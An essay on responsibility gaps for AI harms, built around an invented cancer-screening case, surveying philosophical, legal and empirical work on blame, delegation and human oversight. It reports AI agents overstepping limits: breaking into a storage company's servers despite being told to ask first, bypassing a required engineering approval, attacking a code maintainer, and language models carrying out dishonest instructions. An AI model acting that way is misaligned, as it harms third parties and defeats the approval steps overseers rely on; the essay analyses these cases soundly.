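List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. He describes two ways to give a system moral capacities. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody knows how to write down all the relevant rules. They could also train it on many examples of good moral decisions. A system trained this way may imitate human judgement better, but its behaviour is harder to verify.

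It doesn't seem worth trying to give a screening system moral rules or the ability to make moral judgements. A rule such as "flag every doubtful scan" would express the developer's moral judgement, not the program's. A program that could really weigh a patient's fear of surgery against her risk of cancer would no longer be a specialised system in the ordinary sense.

If an AI system cannot be made responsible, List would require somebody to accept strict liability before anyone uses it, and perhaps to show that they have enough money or insurance to pay for any harm. He also mentions a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", which would record data about their operation, like a flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened.

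*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, rejects both halves of his proposal. It argues that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality, and that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by relying on claims about group responsibility that themselves need justification. If the hospital adopted the system carelessly, it was to blame before it signed anything. Signing obliges a hospital that was not at fault to pay, but does not make it blameworthy.

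The fallback still protects patients, because a developer who must pay for missed tumours has a reason to look for them. But it does not make the AI system responsible for anything.

### Blaming the machine

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a wrong they call agency laundering. Someone launders her agency if she obscures her responsibility by having a technology or process take some action, and lets this prevent others from demanding an account when things go wrong. Their examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions and the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. In agency laundering, unlike in a responsibility gap, somebody is responsible and avoids answering for it. The hospital would be laundering its agency if it told the patients that the program had cleared their scans, and refused to explain why no doctor had looked at them.

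Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion article by a bioethicist, warns that treating AI systems as persons would make such excuses official. Its example involves an AI agent, a more general kind of program. The agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps to maintain a library of computer code, after he rejected its contribution. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight. Even if this was true, that person chose to let it publish with so little oversight.

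List shares the concern and says that nobody should escape liability on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". He could add that blaming the system need not excuse the people behind it. That is true in principle, but a screening system cannot compensate the patients or apologise to them, so blaming it as well does nothing for them and may make it easier for the people responsible to avoid blame.

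Even without AI, an organisation can cut the link between those who make decisions and those who suffer the results. The writer Dan Davies calls such an arrangement an "accountability sink". A rule book can create one as well as a computer can. Suppose a patient telephones the hospital and the receptionist can only repeat that it followed its screening policy. The receptionist did not write the policy, and the managers who did never hear about the call. Saying that the hospital is responsible then creates an accountability sink too, unless someone has to answer on the hospital's behalf.

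Truthdig proposes that a publicly named person should authorise what an AI system may do, remain answerable for it, and have the power to stop it without being penalised. A hospital could appoint such a person for its screening system, but she would also need the authority to order second readings. Without it, she would know more than a receptionist but be no more able to have a scan read again. Davies also worries about lost feedback. If reports of missed cancers never reach anyone who can change how the hospital reads its scans, it will go on missing cancers that its own doctors could have found.

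## Taking responsibility without fault, or leaving the gap open

A hospital can appoint somebody to answer for its screening system, but agreeing to be responsible for something may not make a person responsible for it. Suppose one of the 40 patients died because the system missed her cancer, even though the developer, the managers and the overseeing doctor all took due care. Some philosophers think somebody at the hospital should take responsibility for her death even though nobody was at fault. Others think nobody has to, and that it is sometimes better if nobody does.

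### Accepting blame in advance

In 2015, Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a high-ranking officer or politician should accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do in a war. She would take on blame and punishment even for acts she had no other connection to. She would be bound because she had agreed to this, and agreeing would be a condition of holding the post. Champagne and Tonkens compared her to a patient who takes on the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to someone who takes on duties by accepting a job. The hospital's equivalent would be a chief executive who had to accept the blame for every tumour the system missed as a condition of taking up her post.

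Kiener objects with a dilemma, which Da Silva applies to chief executives as well as commanders. If the chief executive was at fault, she was already to blame, so there was no gap for her to fill. If she was not at fault, blaming her is still a mistake, because to blame someone is to think that she did wrong, or to resent her for it. Kiener thinks she cannot come to deserve blame just by announcing that people may blame her, any more than she could come to deserve hatred that way. Punishing her would also be a mistake, because punishment expresses blame.

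Champagne and Tonkens could reply that criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but such offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, whereas killing prisoners is a war crime. There is a second dilemma. If the commander cannot refuse responsibility once she has the job, she faces conviction for harms she could neither foresee nor prevent, but if she can refuse, the gap may stay open.

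The two comparisons also support less than Champagne and Tonkens need. A patient who agrees to a risky operation gives up some complaints if it goes wrong, but nobody thinks the failure is her fault. Someone who accepts a job takes on duties, and others can blame her if she neglects them, but not simply because something went wrong. By signing, the chief executive could take on a duty to have negative scans reread, or to pay for missed tumours, but she could not take on blame.

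### Taking on a duty to answer

David Enoch argued in 2012 that people can, and sometimes ought to, take responsibility for things they were not responsible for. He limited this to events in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, which are outside her control but close to what she did. Nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets, for example. Enoch discussed Williams's blameless lorry driver. Da Silva notes that on Enoch's view one cannot choose to accept blame, so the driver must be taking on something else, such as a duty to apologise.

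Kiener (2025) treats taking responsibility as a normative power, an ability to create or remove duties just by communicating that one is doing so. Promising is the standard example. If the developer told the family that she took responsibility for the missed tumour, she would owe them an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent similar deaths. Kiener limits the power to people who helped develop or use the system; an apology from a stranger might feel like an insult.

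Kiener's account of why this binds the developer starts from what victims want. The family want an explanation and want somebody to owe it to them, because owing it acknowledges that the death was more than a natural misfortune. They can also release the person who owes it, which gives them some say in what happens next. Kiener adapts this from the philosopher David Owens, who thinks promises bind us partly because it is good for people to have authority over what others owe them.

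Like making a promise, taking responsibility is usually optional. Kiener thinks it can become a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. An employer could also make it a condition of certain jobs. Such a condition seems fairer than Champagne and Tonkens's version because nobody would have to accept punishment.

The power to take responsibility matters less if Kiener is right that people like the developer are already answerable without fault. A volunteer would then mainly be telling the family whom to ask first. The hospital could also achieve much of what the power does with an ordinary promise. If it promised in its screening invitations to explain any cancer it missed to the patient or her family, it would owe this family an explanation whether or not the separate power exists.

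Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm. Goetze calls the connection that creates this duty moral entanglement. Similarly, a mother whose small child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise and offer to pay because she is the child's mother, even if she was watching the child carefully.

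Moral entanglement explains better than an optional power does why the developer would be wrong to stay silent. It is less clear how far the entanglement extends. The engineer who chose the training data may have left the company years ago, and the manager who bought the system had no part in designing it, although she is the person the family will meet.

### Dividing the task in a hospital

Lang and colleagues want several parties to take responsibility together. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a system more accurate than he is classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Unlike the overseeing doctor in the invented hospital, he suspected the right diagnosis before he deferred. Real systems also make this kind of error. In tests, a Google program that reads mammograms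 did better than American radiologists on average but missed some cancers that all six radiologists had found.

Lang and colleagues describe four gaps that an opaque system may leave, and say who should take on each of them:

| Gap | What is hard to do with an opaque system | Who should take it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipatory | Foresee where or for whom the system will fail, and prevent harm | The developer |
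| Explanatory | Tell a patient or her family how the system reached its result | The hospital and its staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm that has already happened | The hospital and its staff |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | The developer |

In practice, the radiologist would apologise, the hospital would help compensate the family, and the developer would use the error to improve the system. Lang and colleagues suggest a frank apology in which the radiologist says that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his responsibility for the patient's health.

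To explain why he would owe this without being at fault, Lang and colleagues borrow the idea of forced supererogation from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond what duty requires, and normally a person can decline it and do something merely acceptable instead. In Cohen's cases, a person can only do something especially praiseworthy or something wrong for which nobody can blame her. Lang and colleagues think that everyone who builds or adopts an opaque system is in this position after an error, because they chose to rely on something they could not fully understand and knew would sometimes fail.

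This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody is to blame. They say that a hospital is culpably ignorant of something whether or not it adopts such a system. If its ignorance is culpable, the hospital is at fault, and by Kiener's dilemma there was no gap. It seems better to say that the hospital accepted some ignorance for a good reason. The hospital is then not to blame, but the family still has a stronger claim to an answer than if lightning had struck her.

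The suggested apology has a similar problem. A doctor who says he has failed seems to be admitting a fault, and the family may then blame him for something he could not have helped. He could express sympathy instead, but Lang and colleagues object that this ignores the responsibility gap. Perhaps he can apologise on the hospital's behalf for the wrong result, without calling it a fault.

### Responsibility shared by everyone involved

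The discussion so far has concerned who should answer for a particular harm. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues more broadly that everyone who takes part in building or using AI should notice injustices in these practices and work to change them.

She draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that all members of a community who can discuss their problems share responsibility for discovering them, solving them, and making sure somebody has each necessary task. Young, who wrote about sweatshops, argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an injustice shares responsibility for overcoming it. This includes consumers and even the exploited workers, though people with more power can do more. Young meant this shared responsibility to supplement individual liability, not replace it.

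People here take on a task without taking on any blame. It binds them because they already take part in the practices that need changing. On Apel's view, the doctors, managers, developer and patients would all have had some responsibility for asking whether anybody was rereading the negative scans. The dead woman's family is included too, though that may sound harsh, because, as Young points out, victims often know things others do not and have the strongest motive to act.

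Young's model is about injustice, though, and not every missed tumour is unjust. The model would clearly apply if the system failed mainly in poorer hospitals with old scanners. It also draws attention to people hospitals rarely consider. Buddeberg's examples include the badly paid workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who label data for AI systems. If such workers labelled the scans, the hospital's patients benefit from their labour and share some responsibility for their working conditions.

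The model offers the grieving family little immediate help. If everyone is responsible for discussing the problem, nobody in particular has to telephone them.

### Why a gap might be worth keeping

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. He defines a tragic choice as one between obligations or values that no decision can fully reconcile, so whatever we choose, we leave undone something we had reason to do.

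Danaher borrows a comparison between beliefs and desires from Bernard Williams. Someone who believes he married on a Friday drops that belief when the calendar shows it was a Saturday. But someone who goes to Aruba for the summer instead of accepting a fellowship in New York may enjoy the holiday and still regret missing the fellowship. Danaher thinks moral conflicts are like conflicting desires. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other.

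He describes three ways of coping with tragic choices:

- *Illusionism* means persuading ourselves that the choice was not tragic. It spares us distress and lets us get on with things, but it depends on ignoring the truth and may not last.
- *Delegation* means getting someone or something else to choose. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may go to an arbitrator. This relieves them, but the burden can fall heavily on others, such as the people who review disturbing posts for Facebook. People who delegate too much may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.
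- *Responsibilisation* means making the choice ourselves and living with it. It develops our moral character, but it can lead to excessive guilt and unfair blame.

A machine can make a tragic choice without being distressed by it, so delegating to a machine avoids one of the main drawbacks of delegating to a person. But we lose this advantage if we then look for a human to bear the responsibility. Danaher concludes that we should sometimes delegate tragic choices to machines and leave the responsibility gap open. He adds that we should delegate only to a system that is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs, and not so often that we stop making moral decisions ourselves.

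Ezio Di Nucci thinks people keep full responsibility for decisions they delegate. If managers let a machine divide up a hospital's budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it directly would not have been, as with the farmers who went to the arbitrator. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anybody responsible for how a tragic choice turns out. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, published an admiring review of Danaher's work by someone who had argued for closing accountability gaps. The reviewer noted that Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than legal liability.

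The hospital arguably did face a tragic choice, since either option would fail some patients whom the other would have helped. But the managers made that choice themselves. They delegated only the reading of scans, and whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact. So Danaher's argument does not show that this death should leave a responsibility gap. The argument better fits a hospital that lets a program decide which patients should have the few available operations first.

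Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring gave a different argument in 2023, which does not depend on tragic choices or distress. They think it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, and that this gives us some reason to prefer automated decisions, especially where the risk of wrongdoing is high. A program that overlooks the tumour wrongs nobody, but a tired doctor who carelessly overlooked it would wrong the patient, and on this view that would be bad for the doctor even if she never found out.

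That may be true, but sparing doctors from wrongdoing could hardly justify using a program that missed more cancers than the doctors do. If the program misses fewer, the hospital already has a much better reason to use it. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring could accept this, since they claim to offer only one reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh.

Demirtas argued in 2025 that responsibility gaps are old, inevitable and unproblematic. He thinks current AI raises no new concern about responsibility, and that the gaps that exist are no reason to avoid using it. Blood tests, for example, sometimes give false results when nobody has made a mistake, but few people would stop using them for that reason. This seems right about a single error. But Matthias worried that such cases would become very common, and pointing out that they have always existed doesn't do much to answer him. A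 hospital that misses 80 fewer cancers can partly answer him, because it has made this kind of harm rarer.

### What the family would get

If somebody takes responsibility, the husband and daughter have a named person who owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology and news of what the hospital has changed. Under Lang and colleagues' proposal, they may also get help with their losses. They still have no one to blame, and nobody can fully explain why the program cleared this scan. They may also wonder what an apology is worth from someone who insists she did nothing wrong.

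If the gap stays open, the hospital can truthfully tell her family that nobody wronged her, and it doesn't need to scapegoat the overseeing doctor. The family could still receive money from the kind of social insurance fund that Danaher favours, which some families would value more than an apology. But nobody would owe them a conversation or have to reread her scan, so they might never learn that a doctor would probably have seen the tumour.

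The two responses overlap, because Enoch, Kiener and Goetze do not try to supply the missing blame and so leave that part of the gap open too. The remaining dispute is over whether somebody must answer to the family, and Danaher's reasons for sparing people are weaker here. It is usually fair to ask a doctor to explain a choice that had no good outcome, even when it would be unfair to punish her for it.

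### Whether tolerated gaps make people careless

A company has less reason to look for errors in its product if it knows nobody will have to answer for them. Lang and colleagues predict that developers who refuse to take responsibility will become callous towards the people they harm, and that doctors who refuse will become complacent and approve whatever the program reports. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this. Refusing responsibility may also have the opposite effect, because people who fear blame sometimes hide mistakes. A hospital that punishes nobody for blameless errors might hear about missed tumours sooner.

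Danaher discusses a related worry, that people will call a choice tragic just to avoid answering for it. He wants them to show openly, before they delegate, that the choice really is tragic and that the benefits are worth the loss of human agency. This could prevent some abuse at the start, but it gives nobody a reason to keep checking the system afterwards. The insurance fund might weaken the incentive to check if every developer paid the same into it. Charging developers more if their systems missed more cancers would restore that incentive, though the scheme would then work much like List's strict liability.

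Danaher also says that much of the benefit of delegation comes from removing forward-looking responsibility, so that people no longer think the choice is up to them. Removing that responsibility would be a mistake in a screening program. The hospital can stop looking for someone to punish and still assign a doctor to reread scans. If nobody rereads the dead woman's scan, the hospital may not discover what kind of tumour the system misses, and when it misses another, the managers can no longer say they took due care.

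## Whether the person who prompts the system can carry the responsibility

The radiographer who submitted the dead woman's scan had little influence on the result. She took a good image and passed it to the program, but she had no say in how suspicious a scan had to look before the program flagged it. She would have been at fault if she had mixed up two patients, but she didn't. Someone who prompts a chat program or an AI agent decides much more, because they choose the goal and often the limits. They may also be the last person to make a choice before the harm occurs, which makes them an obvious target for blame.

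Whether she deserves it depends on what she asked for. Suppose a hospital manager uses a program that decides which patients to call back for further tests, and patients from a poor district miss tests they needed. This could have come about in three ways:

- He told the program to leave out the poor district because its patients rarely pay their bills.
- He told it to halve spending on further tests, and it left out the poor district to do so.
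- He told it to send out this week's letters, and it deleted the poor district from the list in order to finish on time.

### Asking for the harm

The manager who told the program to leave out these patients intended them to miss their tests. He knew what would follow and could have refrained from giving the instruction, so he is to blame without any need for tracing. This holds whether we compare the program to a tool or to an employee. Someone who breaks a window with a hammer is to blame for it, and so is someone who orders an employee to break it. An employee who obeys is also to blame, while the program is not, but the person who gave the order is to blame in both cases.

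*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that a person in the UK who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can be guilty as if he had committed it himself, even if no court convicts whoever carried it out. Krook also considers people whom an AI agent hires online to run physical errands. A courier who does not know that her package contains stolen goods may be an "innocent agent", in which case the guilt belongs to whoever used her. An AI agent cannot have criminal intent either, so a user who gives it a criminal task is in much the same position as someone who deceives a courier.

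### Setting a goal that invites the harm

The manager who told the program to halve spending can say he never wanted anybody to miss a necessary test. That may be true, but he was reckless if he realised the program would probably leave out poor patients and still let it run. If he didn't realise this but should have, he was negligent.

People may prefer a vague goal because it spares them from asking for something dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people do when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a program to do it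 by writing a rule for each of the six numbers, choosing a set of example reports to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | 50% |
| By setting the dial | 15% |

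A second study with 801 people gave almost the same figures, although participants could choose whether to use the program. About half used it, regardless of how they had to instruct it. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to use it when the instructions were vague. Participants therefore do not seem to have sought an excuse, though many used one when it was available.

The labels on the dial did not mention lying, and the researchers had to decide which settings counted as dishonest. Some participants may have turned it one notch without thinking of this as cheating. But the program had to misreport a roll to earn more than an honest report would, and participants would have realised this with a moment's thought. There is also direct evidence that people could foresee the effect of the training examples. A separate group looked at the example sets, and for each set their most common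 prediction of what a program trained on it would do was correct.

So a prompter who gives only a vague goal may know quite well what the system will do. The experiment also suggests judging such goals by whether the system has a harmless way to reach them. If the hospital wastes a lot of money on duplicate tests, the manager could reasonably expect the program to halve spending without hurting anyone. If the hospital has already cut all the waste, he is asking for patients to miss tests they need, even if he doesn't say so.

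### Why a vague order to a person is safer

Managers give vague orders to employees all the time, and usually nobody thinks them reckless. One reason is that employees may refuse an order if it is dishonest, or if it is vague and they see that it would lead to something dishonest. To measure how much this matters, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a human and a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to comply. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people.

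The human and machine agents differed far more than the instructions they received. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, most of the human agents refused, and many reported the die rolls honestly at a cost to themselves. The machine agents were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which people declared earnings subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out between 25 and 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions. The machines carried out about 95 percent of them in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. Newer models have since replaced all four and may refuse more or less often. The sums were also tiny, and people might act differently if they could lose their jobs.

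If something like this difference persists, an instruction that is acceptable when given to a person can be careless when given to a program. A director who tells her accountant to make the figures look as good as possible can partly rely on the accountant's refusal to falsify them. She cannot rely on a program in the same way, so she has to state the limits herself. Köbis and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did, though it usually did not stop the cheating altogether. A prompter who could have prevented much of the risk by adding a sentence is hard to excuse for leaving it out. However, she is negligent only if she should have known that the program might need telling, and many people would assume that it will not break the law for them.

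### The class-booking agent

A system can also fail to follow the right instruction when the prompter does include it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, contains a hypothetical example. The authority had brought together more than twenty people from Singapore's legal community, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, to consider who should bear the loss when an AI agent causes harm.

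In the case, Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant. She keeps her contact and credit card details in an online document and lets the agent read it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or with serious consequences. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The company that stores her document has shut down its service for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the company's servers to get her details. The break-in prolongs the shutdown and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

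AI agents of this kind write out their reasoning as they work. According to this agent's reasoning, breaking in was a serious step that it would normally have asked Alice about, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

IMDA's working group asked what each party had controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
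| Model developer | How the underlying language model was trained and tested | Train it to follow users' instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where this fails |
| Tool provider | The software that lets the agent operate a browser | Perhaps block some dangerous actions, although the software worked as intended |
| Company selling the agent | The agent's design, permissions and approval steps | Test whether it really asks before acting, and add safeguards if it does not |
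| Alice | Her instructions, and any monitoring or approval | Tell it to ask first, which she did, and watch what it does |
| Storage company | The security of its own servers | Protect them to the usual standard, which it did |
| Other customers | Where they kept their documents | Nothing more |

Alice did not intend the break-in. The group observed that when an agent follows its instructions, the law can treat its act as carrying out the intention of the person who gave them. Here the agent departed from its instructions, which makes it hard to find any human intention behind what it did.

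The group disagreed about foresight. Negligence law requires only that a person could have foreseen the type of harm, not how it came about. A company whose trading program steals from other people's accounts may not have expected theft, but it could have expected a trading program to lose people money. Alice might have expected her agent to book the wrong class or spend too much. The group thought it arguable that breaking into a company's servers was out of all proportion to the everyday tasks the agent was for. Some members replied that everyone knows AI agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who uses one has accepted the risk. But Himmelreich pointed out that such a broad notion of foresight would make every harm foreseeable.

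The remaining ground for holding Alice responsible is negligence. The group suggested judging her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, since the company sold the agent to the general public. Such a user could hardly do more than Alice did, short of staying up until midnight to watch the agent, which is what people use an assistant to avoid. If the agent's written reasoning accurately records why it acted, better wording would not have helped either, because the agent considered her instruction and then did not follow it. The group warned that such reasoning is not always accurate.

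Alice therefore seems blameless, whether her agent is more like an employee or a tool. If a human assistant had broken into the servers against her instructions, we would blame him, not her. If a machine had failed in normal use, we would ask whether its manufacturer was at fault. But the agent cannot be blamed as a human assistant could, so the machine comparison is more helpful for finding out who else may be at fault.

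Tracing responsibility leads to the company that sold the agent and the developer of its model. In *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, an executive at Singapore's government technology agency says nobody could have predicted the break-in. This is too generous to the two companies. A member of IMDA's group described a real agent that needed approval from a company's head of engineering before releasing a software fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him. In July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Developers can be expected to know about such cases and test for them. They could also build the approval step into the software that gives the agent access to other systems, so that it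 does not depend on the model obeying a prompt.

Under the selling company's terms of use, Alice remains responsible for whatever the agent does. Agreeing to these terms might oblige her to pay, depending on what the law allows, but, like the chief executive's signature, it could not make her blameworthy. The group worried that if every company along the chain disclaims responsibility, all the responsibility will end up with the user. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This resembles Matthias's point about candles, whose dangers everybody knows, but most people in 2026 probably did not know that a booking assistant might commit a crime.

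Alice would have less of an excuse if her agent had ignored her instruction before and she had gone on using it, or if she had switched off a safeguard because it slowed the agent down. It is also fair to ask her to account for what she did, for instance by giving the storage company her prompt and the agent's records. Sharing them takes little effort, and without them the company may be unable to find out what went wrong.

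### Little credit and full blame

If the agent had simply booked the class, nobody would have thought it much of an achievement by Alice. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people who use language models can expect less credit than they are used to, without a matching reduction in blame. A person has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for something good, but recklessness or negligence is enough to deserve blame for something bad. A student who has a chatbot write her essay deserves little credit if it is good, but she can be fully to blame if she publishes it without checking it and a false medical claim in it harms readers.

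This asymmetry between credit and blame also exists without AI. People blame a driver who hits someone through carelessness, but they don't praise one for arriving without hitting anyone. AI seems to widen the difference because it reduces the work needed to produce a text without reducing the care needed to check it. Widely used guidance for medical journals requires authors to be accountable for all aspects of their work, so a researcher who signs a paper that a model helped to write has to answer even for sentences that earn her no credit. This requirement is one reason some journals do not accept a language model as an author.

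Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post is either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. They gave Robin 12 to 25 points less credit for the useful post when Robin had used an ordinary language model to write it than when Robin had written it without AI. (A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.) Blame for the harmful post did not differ significantly in the United States and China, but in the United Kingdom it was about 11 points higher when Robin had used the model.

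When the model had first been trained on Robin's earlier writing, Robin's credit returned to about the level for a post written without AI, perhaps because participants counted the work that had gone into that writing.

These results fit the asymmetry fairly well, but only for careless users, because Robin always published the post after no more than a quick look. They do not show that people would blame a careful prompter such as Alice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument does not imply that people should, either, since on their view a bad result deserves blame only if somebody was reckless or negligent, or intended it.

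### Control over a picture and control over a harm

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the prompter the author of the output (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). One might think that if prompters do not control the output, they cannot be to blame for it either.

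The US Copyright Office illustrated its view with a picture of a cat in a robe, generated from a prompt. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* (2025) explains that the picture included what the prompt had asked for, but the program had filled in the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and added an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and leaves the program to determine how to express them. It did not think that repeatedly trying new prompts changes this. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* reports that the Office compares prompting to throwing dice.

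Not everyone accepts this. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the program Midjourney, refined it in Photoshop, and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) notes that the Office protects what people contribute by selecting, arranging or modifying a program's output, but critics say that in practice it refuses registration whenever AI produced the expressive parts.

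Even if the Office is right about authorship, its view does not excuse prompters. The man who threw bricks off a roof could not control whom they hit, but he was still to blame. Suppose another man asks a program for a realistic photograph of a local politician taking a bribe, then publishes it as genuine. The program determined the colour of the politician's suit and the size of the envelope. On the Office's view, he may not be the author of the picture, but that does not affect whether he is to blame for the damage to the politician's reputation.

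Authorship depends on control over the details of a work, whereas blame usually requires only that a person could have foreseen and prevented the type of harm that occurred. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between the type of harm and the manner in which it comes about. A prompter may therefore have enough control to be blamed for an output but too little to be its author. Conversely, someone who rewrites every line of a recipe that a program drafted may become the author of the new version, yet be blameless when it makes people ill if she could not have known that an ingredient was dangerous.

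A prompter who makes a picture or a text also has a second chance to prevent harm, because she can look at the result before anybody else sees it. Robin wasted this chance by skimming the post, and the man with the fake photograph had the chance and chose to publish. Alice never had it, because her agent acted while she slept and the other customers' documents were exposed before she could see what it was doing.

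## Whether a human overseer can carry the responsibility

The doctor who oversees the screening system has the chance that Alice lacked, because she sees each result before the hospital acts on it. Organisations often name such a person when somebody asks who is responsible for what a program does. But appointing her makes her responsible for the program's mistakes only if she can do something about them, and for that she needs four things:

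- *Authority*: she may overrule the system without asking permission, and nobody will punish her for doing so in good faith.
- *Time*: she has long enough to look at each scan properly. If 500 results arrive every hour, all she can do is approve them.
- *Information*: she can see the scan as well as the result, and she knows where the system tends to fail, for example on older scanners.
- *Discernment*: she can tell, often enough to be useful, when the system is wrong.

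A hospital can provide authority, time and information if it is willing to pay for them, but discernment is harder to provide, especially when the system is better at the task than the doctor. Matthias thought supervision could then become impossible.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on takes part in the process, but may have too little information and too few options to influence it.

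They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
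2. *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One program seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A screening system could go wrong in the same way if it learned to recognise the type of scanner that cancer clinics use. It might do well in tests and still clear a patient with an obvious tumour because her scan came from a different type of scanner. Tracking does not have to be perfect, though, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability that depends on the system's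 purpose.

The reasons that matter need not be the overseer's. Suppose the managers accept some missed tumours to spare thousands of healthy people a false alarm, and the system sorts scans accordingly. It may then track the managers' reasons even if the overseeing doctor would have preferred a more cautious setting. Checking individual results is therefore neither necessary for meaningful human control nor enough to ensure it, even when someone checks them all.

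Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail when each person has only half of the required understanding. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could happen in the hospital. The developer knows that the system does badly on older scanners, but regards every decision about a patient as the doctor's. The doctor knows that patients will hold her responsible, but has never been told about the problem with older scanners. Appointing another doctor to check her work would not help unless somebody told one of the two doctors about the problem.

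An overseer may also have duties before she starts. Aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey but can override. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check beforehand whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody check it for him. If he neglects this and later finds that he cannot avoid a collision, he may be responsible for it. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they were at fault, the responsibility is theirs. Designers must not make such checks unreasonably difficult.

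By this reasoning, the doctor should ask how many scans she must check per hour and how often the system is wrong on scans from the hospital's own scanners. If the answers show that nobody could do the job and she accepts it without objecting, she is partly responsible for what follows. If she objects and the managers insist, most of the responsibility is theirs. A junior doctor may be unable to refuse the post, but she can usually put her objection in writing.

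### When overruling the system helps

Suppose the hospital now has the doctor read every scan and lets her decide whenever she and the system disagree. They disagree on 160 of the 1,000 patients with cancer. The system is right in 120 of those cases, or three in four, and the doctor is right in the other 40.

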